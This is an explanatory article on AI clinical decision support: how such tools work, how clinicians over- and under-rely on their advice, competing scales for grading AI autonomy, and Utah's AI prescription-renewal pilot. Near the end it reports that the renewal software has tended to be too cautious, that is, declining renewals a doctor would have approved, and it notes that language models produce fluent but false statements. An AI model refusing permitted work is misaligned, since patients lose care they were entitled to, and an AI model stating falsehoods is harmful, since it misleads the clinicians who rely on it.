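# Assistive and autonomous AI in clinical decisions: levels of autonomy and how far clinicians should rely on the advice

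## Clinical decision support and the ways of relying on it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or a patient information or advice about an individual's diagnosis or treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance to manufacturers, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), applies the term broadly, to alerts, reminders, ready-made sets of orders and diagnostic suggestions. Much of this software is assistive, which means a clinician has to interpret the output before anything happens to the patient. For example, a program outlines a suspicious area on a scan, and a radiologist decides whether it is a tumour. Some of the software is autonomous, which means it reaches the clinical conclusion itself. Several scales grade the levels of autonomy in between, but they are inconsistent with one another.

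How much the software should decide alone depends partly on what clinicians do with its advice. There is good reason to keep them in the decision if they catch its mistakes, but their check adds little except delay if they approve whatever it recommends.

### Rules, prediction models and language models

The oldest kind of decision support runs on rules that people write by hand. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes these as IF-THEN statements. For example, if a patient has asthma and a doctor orders a non-selective beta-blocker (a heart drug that can narrow the airways), the software shows a warning. Scores such as CURB-65 for pneumonia are simpler. Each rule that holds true adds points, and the total corresponds to a level of risk. Many rule-based systems can list the rules they applied, as *Interval Coded Scoring* notes, so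 a clinician can see how the system reached its answer. The weakness of these systems is that they show alerts at the wrong moment or without regard to the rest of the case, and clinicians who see too many trivial alerts start dismissing important ones. Rule-based systems are still the majority, according to *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*, a 2025 review.

A second kind is the machine-learning model trained for one prediction, such as whether a skin lesion is malignant or whether a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Developers train it on past cases instead of writing its rules, and the training process adjusts the model until its outputs match the recorded answers as closely as possible. The model can pick up patterns that no expert has described, but clinicians usually cannot tell how it reaches a prediction. Its narrowness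 is also a limitation. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes two hypothetical patients, one getting worse and one recovering, whose measurements are the same at one moment. A model given only those measurements makes the same prediction for both, although one patient is ready to go home and the other will soon need critical care.

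Large language models (LLMs), the models behind tools like ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text and can answer open questions. A clinician can describe a case, get a suggestion and ask a follow-up, which alerts don't allow. *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* highlights this interactivity as the contrast with rule-based systems. Because the questions aren't fixed in advance, no single accuracy figure describes the tool. LLMs also produce fluent but false statements, and *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on infectious-disease consultation, argues that users easily overlook these errors.

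Sokol and colleagues object to the name "decision support" because, they argue, most of these tools give users a finished conclusion that competes with their own judgement instead of supporting their reasoning. This objection applies more to a model that outputs "sepsis: high risk" than to a tool that lists treatment options with the guideline attached.

The first systems only advised. *Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems* traces them to AAPhelp, a 1971 Leeds University program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain. MYCIN followed at Stanford in the mid-1970s. According to *A Multimedia Interactive Education System for Prostate Cancer Patients*, it asked the physician questions, took in laboratory results and gave advice on meningitis and bacteria in the blood. Early systems were slow to use, connected poorly with other hospital systems and often stayed in universities.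 Electronic health records changed that, and by 2013 an estimated 41% of US hospitals with such records also had decision support. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a physician reviewing the images at the point of care. LLMs reached the general public at the end of 2022. In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance on software for clinicians. According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, the 2022 version expected such software to offer more than one option to avoid regulation as a device. The FDA now tolerates a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. The National Law Review's *Ringing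 in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) ties the change to the US administration's push for deregulation and generative AI.

### One recommendation, from record to action

In one of the FDA's examples, a doctor orders digoxin, a heart drug, for a patient whose blood potassium is low, which makes the drug more toxic. The order prompts the software to fetch the latest potassium result from the patient's record. The program's inference engine, as Sutton and colleagues call it, finds that the result is below the laboratory's lower limit, and a warning appears on the ordering screen. The doctor reads the warning and weighs it against whatever else is known. For example, the result may be four days old, and the patient may have had potassium since. The doctor then cancels the order, corrects the potassium first, or goes ahead, and only this last step changes what happens to the patient.

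A prediction model follows the same route, except that the engine calculates a probability and someone has to choose the level that triggers a warning. An LLM writes prose, so the clinician has to find the recommendation in it and check the reasoning. An autonomous system's conclusion is used without a clinician assessing the case.

Decision support can fail well before its advice reaches the clinician. Sutton and colleagues describe an alert meant to prompt vaccination after removal of the spleen, which leaves people prone to infection. The rule was sound, but the alert looked for the operation on the patient's problem list. Of the patients whose records mentioned the operation, 71% did not have it on that list, so the alert never fired for them.

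Clinicians have difficulty knowing how much weight an AI output deserves. Those whom Health Education England interviewed for *Aspects of clinical reasoning and decision making (CRDM)* thought it best to treat the output as an estimate, much like an outside opinion. They already do this with laboratory tests. But a laboratory test tends to err at a fairly steady rate across broad groups of patients, while a model's errors may depend on features of the data that nobody has identified. US law relies heavily on the clinician's judgment. To stay outside device regulation, software must let the clinician independently review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions doesn't meet this requirement, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review.

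### How often an alarm is right

Three numbers describe how well software detects a disease. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients it flags. Specificity is the share of well patients it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are ill, which is what a clinician looking at an alarm needs to know.

Take 1,000 patients of whom 10% are ill, and software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Of the 100 ill patients it flags 90 and misses 10. Of the 900 well patients it clears 810 and flags 90. That makes 180 alarms, of which 90 are true:

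positive predictive value = 90 / (90 + 90) = 50%

So software that is right about 900 patients in 1,000 is right about only half of those it flags. It is far more reliable for the 820 patients it does not flag, of whom 810, or about 99%, are well. These inputs are realistic. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% for the 2018 eye-screening system. The 50% figure would change if the disease were rarer or more common, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

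The phrase "false positive rate" can mean the share of well patients who get an alarm (10% in the example) or, loosely, the share of alarms that are false (50%). Health Education England reports a false positive rate of 75% for the PSA blood test for prostate cancer without defining the term. That could mean that 75% of men without prostate cancer test positive, or that 75% of positive results are false.

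### Four outcomes of advice

Reliance means acting on the software's advice. Because the advice can be right or wrong, and the clinician can follow it or not, there are four possible outcomes. The names in the table below come from *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Other researchers use different names. For example, in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) call the same outcomes correct and detrimental "adherence" and corrective and detrimental "overriding".

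The counts come from an experiment by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), reported in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. They gave 21 written cases to each of 68 health professionals, 59 of whom were nurses. Each case came with an AI recommendation, and 11 of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong.

| | Followed | Rejected |
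|---|---|---|
| Advice right (680) | Appropriate acceptance: 568 | Underreliance: 112 |
| Advice wrong (748) | Overreliance: 374 | Appropriate rejection: 374 |

Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about a sixth of the right ones. The study is a small pilot with a paid online panel, and the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the counts in the right-hand column are somewhat too high. The recommendations were also wrong more than half the time, and a product with that error rate would not stay in clinical use for long. The numbers are therefore more useful for illustrating how the table works than for estimating what happens on a ward.

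The two rows have to be kept separate because the overall rate of following advice gives very little information. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is right in two out of three yes-or-no cases and a person who follows it in two out of three. If the person overrides the one wrong answer, all three decisions are right. If the person overrides a right answer and accepts the wrong one, only one decision is right. The rate of reliance is 67% in both cases, but accuracy is 100% in the first and 33% in the second.

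The table also doesn't show whether the advice changed anyone's decision. A nurse who accepts a wrong diagnosis may have reached the same one alone. For this reason, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts reliance only where the person's first answer differs from the advice, which requires recording a decision before the advice appears. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, did this with 223 dermatologists who classified skin lesions as benign or malignant. When the dermatologists' first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept it in 487 of 569 cases (86%). Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point. The problem here was underreliance, whereas the nurses'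 acceptance of wrong advice suggests overreliance, but the two studies measured different things, so a direct comparison would be unfair.

Clinicians can also follow advice partially. Sepsis treatment involves choosing amounts of fluid and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) sorted decisions by whether they matched a plan the AI had mentioned, were one step away from it, or were further away. In one group, participants moved to neighbouring treatments selectively, depending on the quality of the advice. This partial following, which a simple split between followed and rejected advice would have missed, helped keep their decisions good.

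Overreliance and underreliance may not be equally harmful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of a chatbot for community health workers, treats overreliance as the worse error because a worker who accepts a wrong answer may give the wrong dose, while one who rejects a right answer falls back on training and supervisors. That seems right where the fallback is decent, but less convincing where the software has detected something that the usual care would miss.

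### Automation bias and trust

Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, is one cause of overreliance. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues, who describe people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces commission errors (acting on wrong advice) and omission errors (failing to act because the software gave no prompt). Omission errors fit the table only if silence counts as advice that nothing is wrong.

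*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reported an experiment with prescribing alerts in 2017, before today's AI tools. Correct decision support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than in a control condition with no software. Cooley criticises the FDA for basing its concern about automation bias on a single aeronautics paper from 2004. That citation is weak support, but the prescribing experiment is clinical evidence for the same effect.

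Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, whereas reliance is behaviour. Küper and colleagues take their definition of trust from Lee and See, who call it "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person vulnerable. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, participants rated the wrong recommendations about 0.8 of a point lower on a seven-point scale but still accepted half of them. Calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the accuracy of the advice on the case at hand, would therefore not be enough unless people also acted on it. Evidence on whether experts do so is limited, since 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and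 Papangelis reviewed used novices.

Six factors affect whether following the advice will help a particular patient. One is task complexity, since a yes-or-no reading of a photograph leaves less room for error than a sepsis plan with many possible doses. Model-task fit is how closely a model's use matches what its developers built and tested it to do. Clinician trust affects whether clinicians consider good advice and challenge bad advice. Data quality determines whether the software receives the facts it needs, which it did not in the case of the missing spleen operations. Population match is how closely the patients resemble those in the training and test data. The last factor is the degree of review. A clinician may check every output before anyone acts on it, check afterwards, or check only a sample.

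## How the autonomy of a medical AI system is graded

A level of autonomy is a grade for how much of a decision the software makes and what part a clinician keeps. Several groups have proposed scales for use in paying for medical services, arguing that a system is safe, assessing risk, or surveying research. Because these purposes differ, the same product can be near the top of one scale and near the bottom of another.

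### The billing taxonomy

In the US, one set of grades for AI appears in the American Medical Association's (AMA) *CPT Appendix S*. The AMA publishes Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes that insurers use to track and pay for medical services. A company that wants a code for its product uses the appendix to choose the right word for the code's description, and the CPT Editorial Panel uses it to review the application. The panel accepted a revised version in May 2026, which takes effect in January 2027, according to the AMA's *CPT® Editorial Panel Summary of Panel Actions* (2026). The AMA counted 43 AI-related codes in September 2026.

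The category depends on what the software produces and the role that output has in care. Software is assistive when it supplies clinically relevant data without drawing a conclusion or deriving a parameter, which is a quantity or category such as an index, a score or a classification. A physician has to interpret assistive output and write the report. For billing, a risk score normally belongs in the next category up, even though most people would call it "assistive" if a doctor has to interpret it before anything happens.

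A system is augmentative if its output is a parameter that differs in kind from its input. Adding, averaging or measuring the input is not enough. Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022), in *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*, give the example of fractional flow reserve, which software can estimate from a heart scan. It measures how far a narrowed coronary artery restricts blood flow. If clinicians already use an equivalent measure, the developer should show that the software's version matches it. If the measure is new, the developer needs evidence that it affects how clinicians manage patients.

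Software is autonomous when it derives parameters and also interprets them, with no physician involved at the time. There are three levels:

- Level I: the software recommends a definitive diagnosis or a specific treatment, and a physician has to accept or reject the recommendation.
- Level II: the software recommends an action that will go ahead, but a physician has a reasonable opportunity to stop it first, for example after an alert.
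- Level III: the software starts the action itself, and the action continues unless a physician intervenes. The physician still reviews performance, typically over several interventions.

"Autonomous" describes who reaches the conclusion, so it includes software that cannot act on a patient without a doctor's agreement. Richard Frank, who co-chaired the working group behind the taxonomy, told the AMA that autonomous devices would remain under the judgment of a prudent physician. The revised text similarly limits "automatically" to the algorithm's work in getting from input to output.

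Frank and colleagues preferred "autonomous" to "automated", which appeared in the original code for eye screening until the panel replaced it in February 2022. In their view, "automated" suggests little more than an efficient workflow, and a task can run automatically on every patient without anyone judging that a given patient needs it. For example, software may measure volumes on every chest scan a hospital stores, even though the measurement has proven use for only some of those patients.

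### What the 2026 revision changed

The 2025 edition of the AMA's *Appendix S* classified services by the work the machine did. Assistive software detected data, augmentative software analysed or quantified it, and autonomous software interpreted it. In the accompanying table, the row "analyzes data" was marked "no" for assistive software and "yes" for the other two. This distinction was hard to apply, because software has to analyse an image in some sense to detect anything in it. The later revision classifies services by the software's output instead, and uses the derived parameter to separate assistive from augmentative software.

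Augmentative software used to require a physician's interpretation and report in every case. Under the revised text, it may or may not need a physician to interact with it, and the AMA expects existing codes, such as those for ordinary consultations, to cover most of the related work. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Appendix S from A to Z* (2026) consists largely of two reviews of the new text written by language models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. According to the Claude review, the change in the physician's role matters most for payment, because a developer's score may not bring the physician a separate fee.

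The definitions of the autonomous levels also changed. Frank and colleagues originally summarised them as interpreting (Level I), interpreting and recommending (Level II), and interpreting, recommending and acting (Level III). In the revised text, Level I software also makes recommendations. The earlier text gave "likelihood of pathophysiology" as an example of an autonomous conclusion, but assistive output may now contain the phrase "likelihood of". If classified by wording alone, a product could therefore drop from autonomous, the highest category, to assistive, the lowest, with no change to the software.

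### Who decides, who watches and who is responsible

*Levels of Autonomy & Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) presents a scale for safety engineering, adapted from self-driving cars. It grades systems by how the AI and the human share a decision, using drug dosing as the running example.

| Level | What the AI does | What the human does | Who decides and bears responsibility |
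|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Gives standard care | Human |
| 1 | Suggests a decision | Chooses whether to look at it and follow it | Human |
| 2 | Makes decisions, such as changing a dose | Watches continuously and can take over | Human |
| 3 | Makes decisions and asks for help when uncertain | Is available as backup | AI |
| 4 | Makes every decision within its scope | Provides no backup | AI |

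The safety requirements rise with the level. At level 1 they are low because the clinical team should be able to work without the AI, so a fault should have little effect on the team's decisions. A level 3 system has to detect when its output may be wrong, since nobody is monitoring it all the time. Festor and colleagues give the example of ventilators that adapt to the patient while weaning them off breathing support. In 2021 they thought level 4 was unrealistic for drug dosing and doubted that it would ever be desirable in healthcare.

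The assumption about level 1 looks optimistic, because participants in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment accepted wrong recommendations even though they were free to reject them. A system can be classed as level 1 while its errors reach patients about as often as they would at a higher level. Level 2 has a similar weakness, because it depends on the person watching to notice a bad decision in time.

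Festor and colleagues also argue that two systems at the same level can need very different evidence. In closed-loop sedation, an anaesthetist sets a precise goal, the concentration of drug wanted in the brain, and the machine adjusts the flow to reach it. Festor and colleagues' own system, the AI Clinician, recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. It uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns a strategy that maximises some long-run measure of success. It is supposed to improve on the doctors whose past decisions it learned from, so agreement with them can't show whether it is right. There is no agreed best treatment for sepsis to compare it with, and developers can't let it experiment on patients. The effects of one dose also appear at different times, since blood pressure responds at once, the kidneys respond hours or days later, and the final outcome may be weeks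 away. Festor and colleagues think autonomy really begins when a system stops working to a precise human specification, which is a sensible point, but their numbered levels don't record it.

### Backup and setting

Bitterman and colleagues proposed a scale in 2020 because they found the usual choice between "assistive" and "autonomous" too coarse. Their summary, *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, presents it as a risk-based model for regulation and clinical evaluation. The grade depends on three factors. The first is who monitors the patient for medical events and responds to them. The second is what backup decision-maker exists and whether that person is available. The third is how specific the setting is, meaning the medical domain, health system and population in which the software is meant to work.

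The first two overlap heavily with the scale of Festor and colleagues, but specificity adds a measure of how widely a system can be used. A system that works only for one disease in one kind of clinic ranks lower than one that works anywhere, and level 5, the top, means full autonomy in any medical setting. Bitterman and colleagues thought level 5 was unlikely to be achieved safely soon, because each new domain and population needs its own clinical evaluation. Level 4, the top of Festor and colleagues' scale, requires only that the AI handle everything within its defined scope, so a very narrow device with no human backup could reach it while remaining far below level 5 on Bitterman and colleagues' scale.

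In Bitterman's model, liability depends on the level of autonomy. The clinician is liable when the software is assistive. At level 3, where a clinician is the backup operator, liability depends on whether the AI caused the error directly or the clinician made it after stepping in. This seems more workable than the last column of Festor and colleagues' table, which assigns responsibility to "AI". A court can't collect damages from software, so in practice someone else has to be held liable.

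### Scales from 2026

Newer systems include medical agents. An agent is software, usually built around a language model, that plans a task, uses other tools, remembers earlier steps and acts on the results. Zhu, Tian and colleagues grade such agents on three levels in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), mainly with medical imaging in mind. At Level 1 (assisted), the agent answers queries, proposes findings or fills in report templates, and a clinician confirms every decision. At Level 2 (cooperative), it breaks a task into steps and runs them, and a clinician reviews the result before any clinical action. At Level 3 (fully autonomous), it runs the whole workflow, from checking image quality through diagnosis and report to scheduling the follow-up, and calls a human only for exceptions.

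Zhu and colleagues write that no current system fully achieves Level 3. The eye-screening system of 2018 is autonomous, but it does only one task in the long chain that Level 3 requires. The scale measures both how much of the work the agent does and how little supervision it gets.

In a study of research activity, *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, Rokach (2026) sorts registered trials using a different scale, whose four levels start lower than the others. Level 1 software runs silently and has no influence on care. Level 2 software advises clinicians, who keep full authority. Level 3 software is part of the workflow and can, for example, enter orders or move a patient up the queue. Level 4 software changes treatment without a human having to review each decision. The definitions are not entirely consistent, because one subdivision of Level 2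 covers AI whose output directly triggers a clinical action without mandatory review, even though clinicians are meant to keep full authority at that level.

### Three systems on five scales

Three kinds of system show how far the scales diverge: a tool that marks lesions for a radiologist, an eye-screening system like the one from 2018, and a system that keeps adjusting a sedative during surgery unless an anaesthetist stops it.

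| Scale | Lesion marker | Eye screening | Dosing unless stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPT Appendix S (revised) | Assistive | Autonomous Level I | Autonomous Level III |
| Festor and colleagues (0 to 4) | Level 1 | Level 1 if treatment is the decision, level 3 if diagnosis is | Level 2 under constant watch, level 3 with backup only |
| Bitterman and colleagues (up to 5) | Assistive | Autonomous, in a narrow setting | Level 3, with a clinician as backup |
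| Zhu and colleagues (1 to 3) | Level 1 | No exact fit | No exact fit |
| Rokach (1 to 4) | Level 2 | Level 2, or 3 if the result triggers a referral | Level 4 |

The people who built the scales made only some of these placements. Frank and colleagues listed the codes for lesion marking as assistive, and the revised billing table puts eye screening at Level I, according to the Claude review in Discoveries in Health Policy. Festor and colleagues placed closed-loop sedation at level 2. The rest come from applying the definitions literally, and some could reasonably be placed differently.

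The scales give the lesion marker fairly similar grades, but this depends on small features of the tool. If the tool also printed a validated malignancy score beside each outline, it would probably become augmentative for billing but stay at level 1 on Festor and colleagues' scale.

Eye screening is harder to place because its level depends on which decision is being graded. Festor and colleagues put software that detects strokes and alerts physicians at level 1, since it only supports the physicians' decisions. By the same reasoning, the eye system is at level 1 because a clinician decides what to do about the diagnosis, but no human makes the diagnosis. This matters most for patients with a negative result. A clinician sees the patients the system flags and may catch a mistake, but a patient it wrongly clears may not see anyone about it until the next screening, in which case the software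 made the final decision.

Neither the eye system nor the dosing system fits the scale for agents. Both act or reach conclusions without the prior review that Level 2 requires, but neither runs the whole workflow, as Level 3 requires. Zhu and colleagues seem to have assumed that systems become more independent as they handle a wider range of tasks, but the medical devices with the longest record of working independently handle a narrow range.

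The scales disagree most sharply about software that recommends one treatment, which a physician must then accept or reject. The billing scale classes this as autonomous Level I, while Festor and colleagues place it at level 1 of 4, comparable to a satnav that suggests a turn. The disagreement affects real products. AAPC's *CPT® 0741T, Under Remote Insulin Dose Calculation and Monitoring System*, the entry for an existing billing code, describes a "remote autonomous algorithm–based recommendation system" for insulin doses. If a person decides whether to follow each recommendation, the system has the lowest level of AI involvement on Festor and colleagues' scale.

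Each answer is reasonable for its purpose. An insurer wants to know whether a physician did the interpretive work, because that is what it would pay for. A safety engineer wants to know whether a person can stop a wrong output from affecting the patient. Problems arise when a grade assigned for one purpose is used for another. For example, Bitterman and colleagues report that the AMA recommends holding developers liable for errors by autonomous AI. Under the AMA's billing definition of autonomous AI, a developer would then be liable for a Level I recommendation that a physician had considered and accepted. Probably no one intended this, and the AMA made the recommendation before the taxonomy existed.

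### Criticism of the billing categories

Bruce Quinn, a physician and strategy consultant, objects that the billing categories combine several separate questions. In Discoveries in Health Policy's *Some Thoughts on the Revisions to AMA Appendix S for Software-Intensive Services* (2026), written a month before the panel's vote, Quinn lists detection, the generation of parameters, interpretation, physician involvement and actions the machine starts. A single scale with three categories can't capture all of these. Quinn adds that readers already attach meanings to "assistive", "augmentative" and "autonomous", and would prefer neutral numbered types.

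The Claude review makes the same objection more precisely. It separates the kind of output (data, parameter or interpretation) from the physician's role (required, conditional or absent). The categories work when more advanced output comes with less physician involvement, but some products don't follow this pattern. For example, a simple threshold alarm that changes a treatment based on a raw sensor reading derives no parameter, which suggests it is assistive, yet it acts on the patient with no physician involved. The review also says that closed-loop insulin delivery fits no category. This example is less convincing, because choosing and delivering a dose could plausibly count as interpretation followed by action, which is Level III.

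A stronger example is the line between assistive and augmentative software, which the panel had set out to sharpen. Assistive output may include the phrase "risk for", but risk scores are augmentative. In the AMA's 2025 table, the example of assistive software is an algorithm that assesses the risk of cardiac dysfunction from an electrocardiogram, and according to the Claude review, the revised table still classes it as assistive. Yet a probability calculated from an electrocardiogram looks very much like a derived parameter. Levels II and III also overlap. If an alert gives the physician 30 seconds to cancel an action and the action then proceeds, the chance to cancel suggests Level II, but the fact that it went ahead because nobody intervened suggests Level III.

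The appendix has definitions and a table but no decision tree for settling cases like these. Quinn proposed having four experts independently classify 20 or 30 products and measuring how often they agreed beyond chance. Quinn expects the agreement to be "distressingly low", but this is a guess, with no data either way. The test would cost little compared with getting payment categories wrong.

The AMA tells applicants to consult the appendix if their service is AI-enabled, but the appendix doesn't define AI. This makes it hard to decide whether the appendix applies to a service. Quinn describes a panel meeting at which some members think a service is AI, others agree with the applicant that it isn't, and nothing in the text can settle the disagreement. The missing definition doesn't affect how a product is then classified, since a simple regression and a neural network with the same output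 get the same category.

The CPT Editorial Panel classifies products by their output rather than the method behind it because CPT codes describe services to patients. Frank and colleagues argue that the term "AI" is neither sufficient nor necessary to describe what any medical product is for, and they wanted the categories to cover older expert systems as well as machine learning. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* adds that classifying by output should keep the framework from needing constant restructuring as technology changes. The revision followed more than four years of applications and discussions with dozens of insurers, companies, specialty societies and government agencies. Many had asked for clearer boundaries, so the panel rewrote the definitions but kept the three categories.

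Keeping the existing names has some value, because new ones would have meant rewriting code descriptions. At the meeting that approved the revision, for example, the panel also accepted three codes for "augmentative algorithmic analysis" of cancer tissue. The Claude review suggests the panel may also have wanted to avoid a decision tree because it would commit them to outcomes in cases they have not yet heard, though the AMA's account doesn't mention this. None of these reasons explains why the panel could not keep the categories and add a decision tree, or at least publish the results of a trial run.

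In September 2026, Quinn went further in Discoveries in Health Policy's *AMA's Appendix S* (2026), proposing to replace the categories with Classes I, II and III. The classes would be based on mutually exclusive rules, and human control would be handled separately. Quinn published the proposal then because the panel was about to consider writing Appendix S more firmly into the process for new codes.

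Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*, replace a single scale of autonomy with eight dimensions that describe what a clinical AI can do. These include the condition, the care setting, the task and whom the system deals with. The authority that people assign to the system is only one of the eight. They argue that testing a system at one combination of these dimensions provides minimal evidence about another, so knowing only that a system is "level 3" gives little indication of where it is safe. However, the dimensions produce billions of combinations, and nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them. Using the scheme in practice would require some way to judge which combinations are similar enough for evidence about one to apply to another, which brings back much of the judgment that the framework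 was meant to make explicit.

### How many systems sit at each level

The best available count comes from Rokach, who identified 8,532 AI-related trials on the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov up to the end of April 2026. He gives a total by autonomy only for Level 4, the systems that change treatment without review of each decision. There are 184 of them, or about 2%. For the rest, the nearest substitute is how far each trial has moved towards routine care:

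| Stage of the trial | Trials | Does the AI's output reach care? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on past data | 3,259 (38%) | No |
| Silent running on live data | 1,802 (21%) | No |
| Testing recommendations in care | 3,368 (39%) | Yes, as advice |

In about 59% of the trials, the software did not influence anyone's treatment. Most of the others tested software that gave advice. A trial's stage is classified separately from its level of autonomy, and the 184 Level 4 trials overlap with these stages. Only six trials have "semi-autonomous" as their stage, and Rokach attributes the mismatch with the 184 to inconsistent descriptions in the registry.

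The figures also need some caution because Rokach used a language model to classify the trials from their registry entries. Ear, nose and throat medicine came first among the specialties, with 1,994 trials against 1,295 for oncology. He explains this by the number of AI systems that work with endoscopes, but mislabelling seems at least as likely. Trials are also a poor proxy for products, because one device can have many trials and a hospital can adopt software without registering any.

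Even so, the concentration at Level 4 is probably real. Of the 184 trials, 125 (68%) concern closed-loop control of blood glucose in diabetes, usually through an "artificial pancreas" that reads a sensor and adjusts the insulin. About ten involve anaesthesia or sedation, and about ten more involve breathing support or oxygen. A few others control blood pressure or stimulate nerves. In most of these applications, the machine can measure a signal continuously and steer it towards a target. Glucose control also had three decades of engineering behind it and an established route through FDA review.

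One of the anaesthesia trials goes beyond this pattern. It tests a reinforcement-learning algorithm that sets the dose of the sedative ciprofol during surgical abortion, with no anaesthetist involved in dosing, and compares it with manual dosing by experienced anaesthetists. The algorithm aims for a predefined range of sedation, which makes it easier to judge than the sepsis system, but it determines on its own how to keep the patient within that range.

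## The case for leaving the decision with a clinician

The American Medical Association maintains billing categories for autonomous software, but in June 2026 its delegates adopted policies under which AI should be "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker". Another of their resolutions is less absolute. According to Henry, in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, it calls for laws requiring autonomous tools to work within a physician-led team, at the treating physician's direction, and to have auditable data on their safety. The eye-screening system of 2018 could meet those conditions if a physician orders the test, but a program that patients reach through a website, with no treating physician involved, could not.

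In Utah, the start-up Doctronic has run a state-approved pilot since January 2026 in which AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. A physician approves each renewal at first, and the plan is to drop that approval if the results satisfy the state. Much of the recent argument about the clinician's role has been about this pilot, partly because renewing a prescription looks like one of the least demanding things a doctor does. If the case for a human decision holds there, it should hold for most harder tasks too.

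### What a renewal involves

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) does not consider prescription renewal a clerical task and says every refill needs a fresh look at the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without this review, patients may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, the family physician Alan Smith, gave AP the example of blood thinners, which were on Doctronic's list and become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer or another source of internal bleeding. Speaking personally, Smith said that many patients' history or situation has changed when they return after six months.

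Doctronic's chatbot looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks the patient about the medicine and their medical history. The database can confirm that someone prescribed a blood thinner, but it has no record of an undiagnosed ulcer, and the patient may not think a vague stomach ache is worth mentioning. A doctor in the room might notice that the patient looks pale. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, says in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn* (Nolan, 2026) that even routine care needs someone who can recognise when a case isn't routine. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, says that laboratory monitoring, other illnesses and whether the patient is actually taking the drug also matter. It argues that a refill request is sometimes a chance to catch a worsening condition.

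Doctors also use a prescription's expiry date to bring patients in for visits. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that these visits cover preventive care and problems unrelated to the drug. Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen warn in a 2026 *New England Journal of Medicine* article, extracted in gutsandgrowth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*, that renewals with no defined end point may remove the conversation in which a doctor and patient decide to stop a medicine.

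All of this assumes that a doctor who renews a prescription also reassesses the patient. A doctor who approves a refill on a screen between appointments sees the record and little else. That doctor would notice no more than the software does, and possibly less, because Utah requires the software to ask about side effects, allergies and effectiveness every time. Much of the board's and the College's case depends on how often a doctor's renewal catches a problem, but neither letter gives a figure. The state also requires patients to see a physician at regular intervals, in person or by video, so the pilot removes only some contacts with doctors.

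Gerke, Parikh and Cohen make a narrower argument that is easier to defend. They consider autonomous renewal inappropriate for drugs that need frequent dose changes and for patients whose condition could change rapidly, because a physician has to spot early signs of toxicity or organ failure. They accept that it may help in "narrowly defined clinical contexts", as quoted in University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions*. By this reasoning, a blood thinner shouldn't be on the same list for autonomous renewal as a heartburn tablet. Utah has moved some way towards this view by removing several drugs from its list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

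### Agreement rates and accountability

Doctronic says its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. Whyte's answer is that even a small error rate means real harm at scale, and the company told Nolan it could serve tens of thousands of patients in its first year. For 20,000 renewals, a disagreement rate of 0.8% gives

20,000 × 0.008 = 160 disagreements

These figures don't show how many patients would be harmed. The doctor may be wrong in some of the 160 cases, and in others the software may have been too cautious, as the head of Utah's AI office says it has tended to be so far. The 19,840 agreements don't prove the software is safe either, because a doctor and a program working from the same incomplete record can miss the same ulcer.

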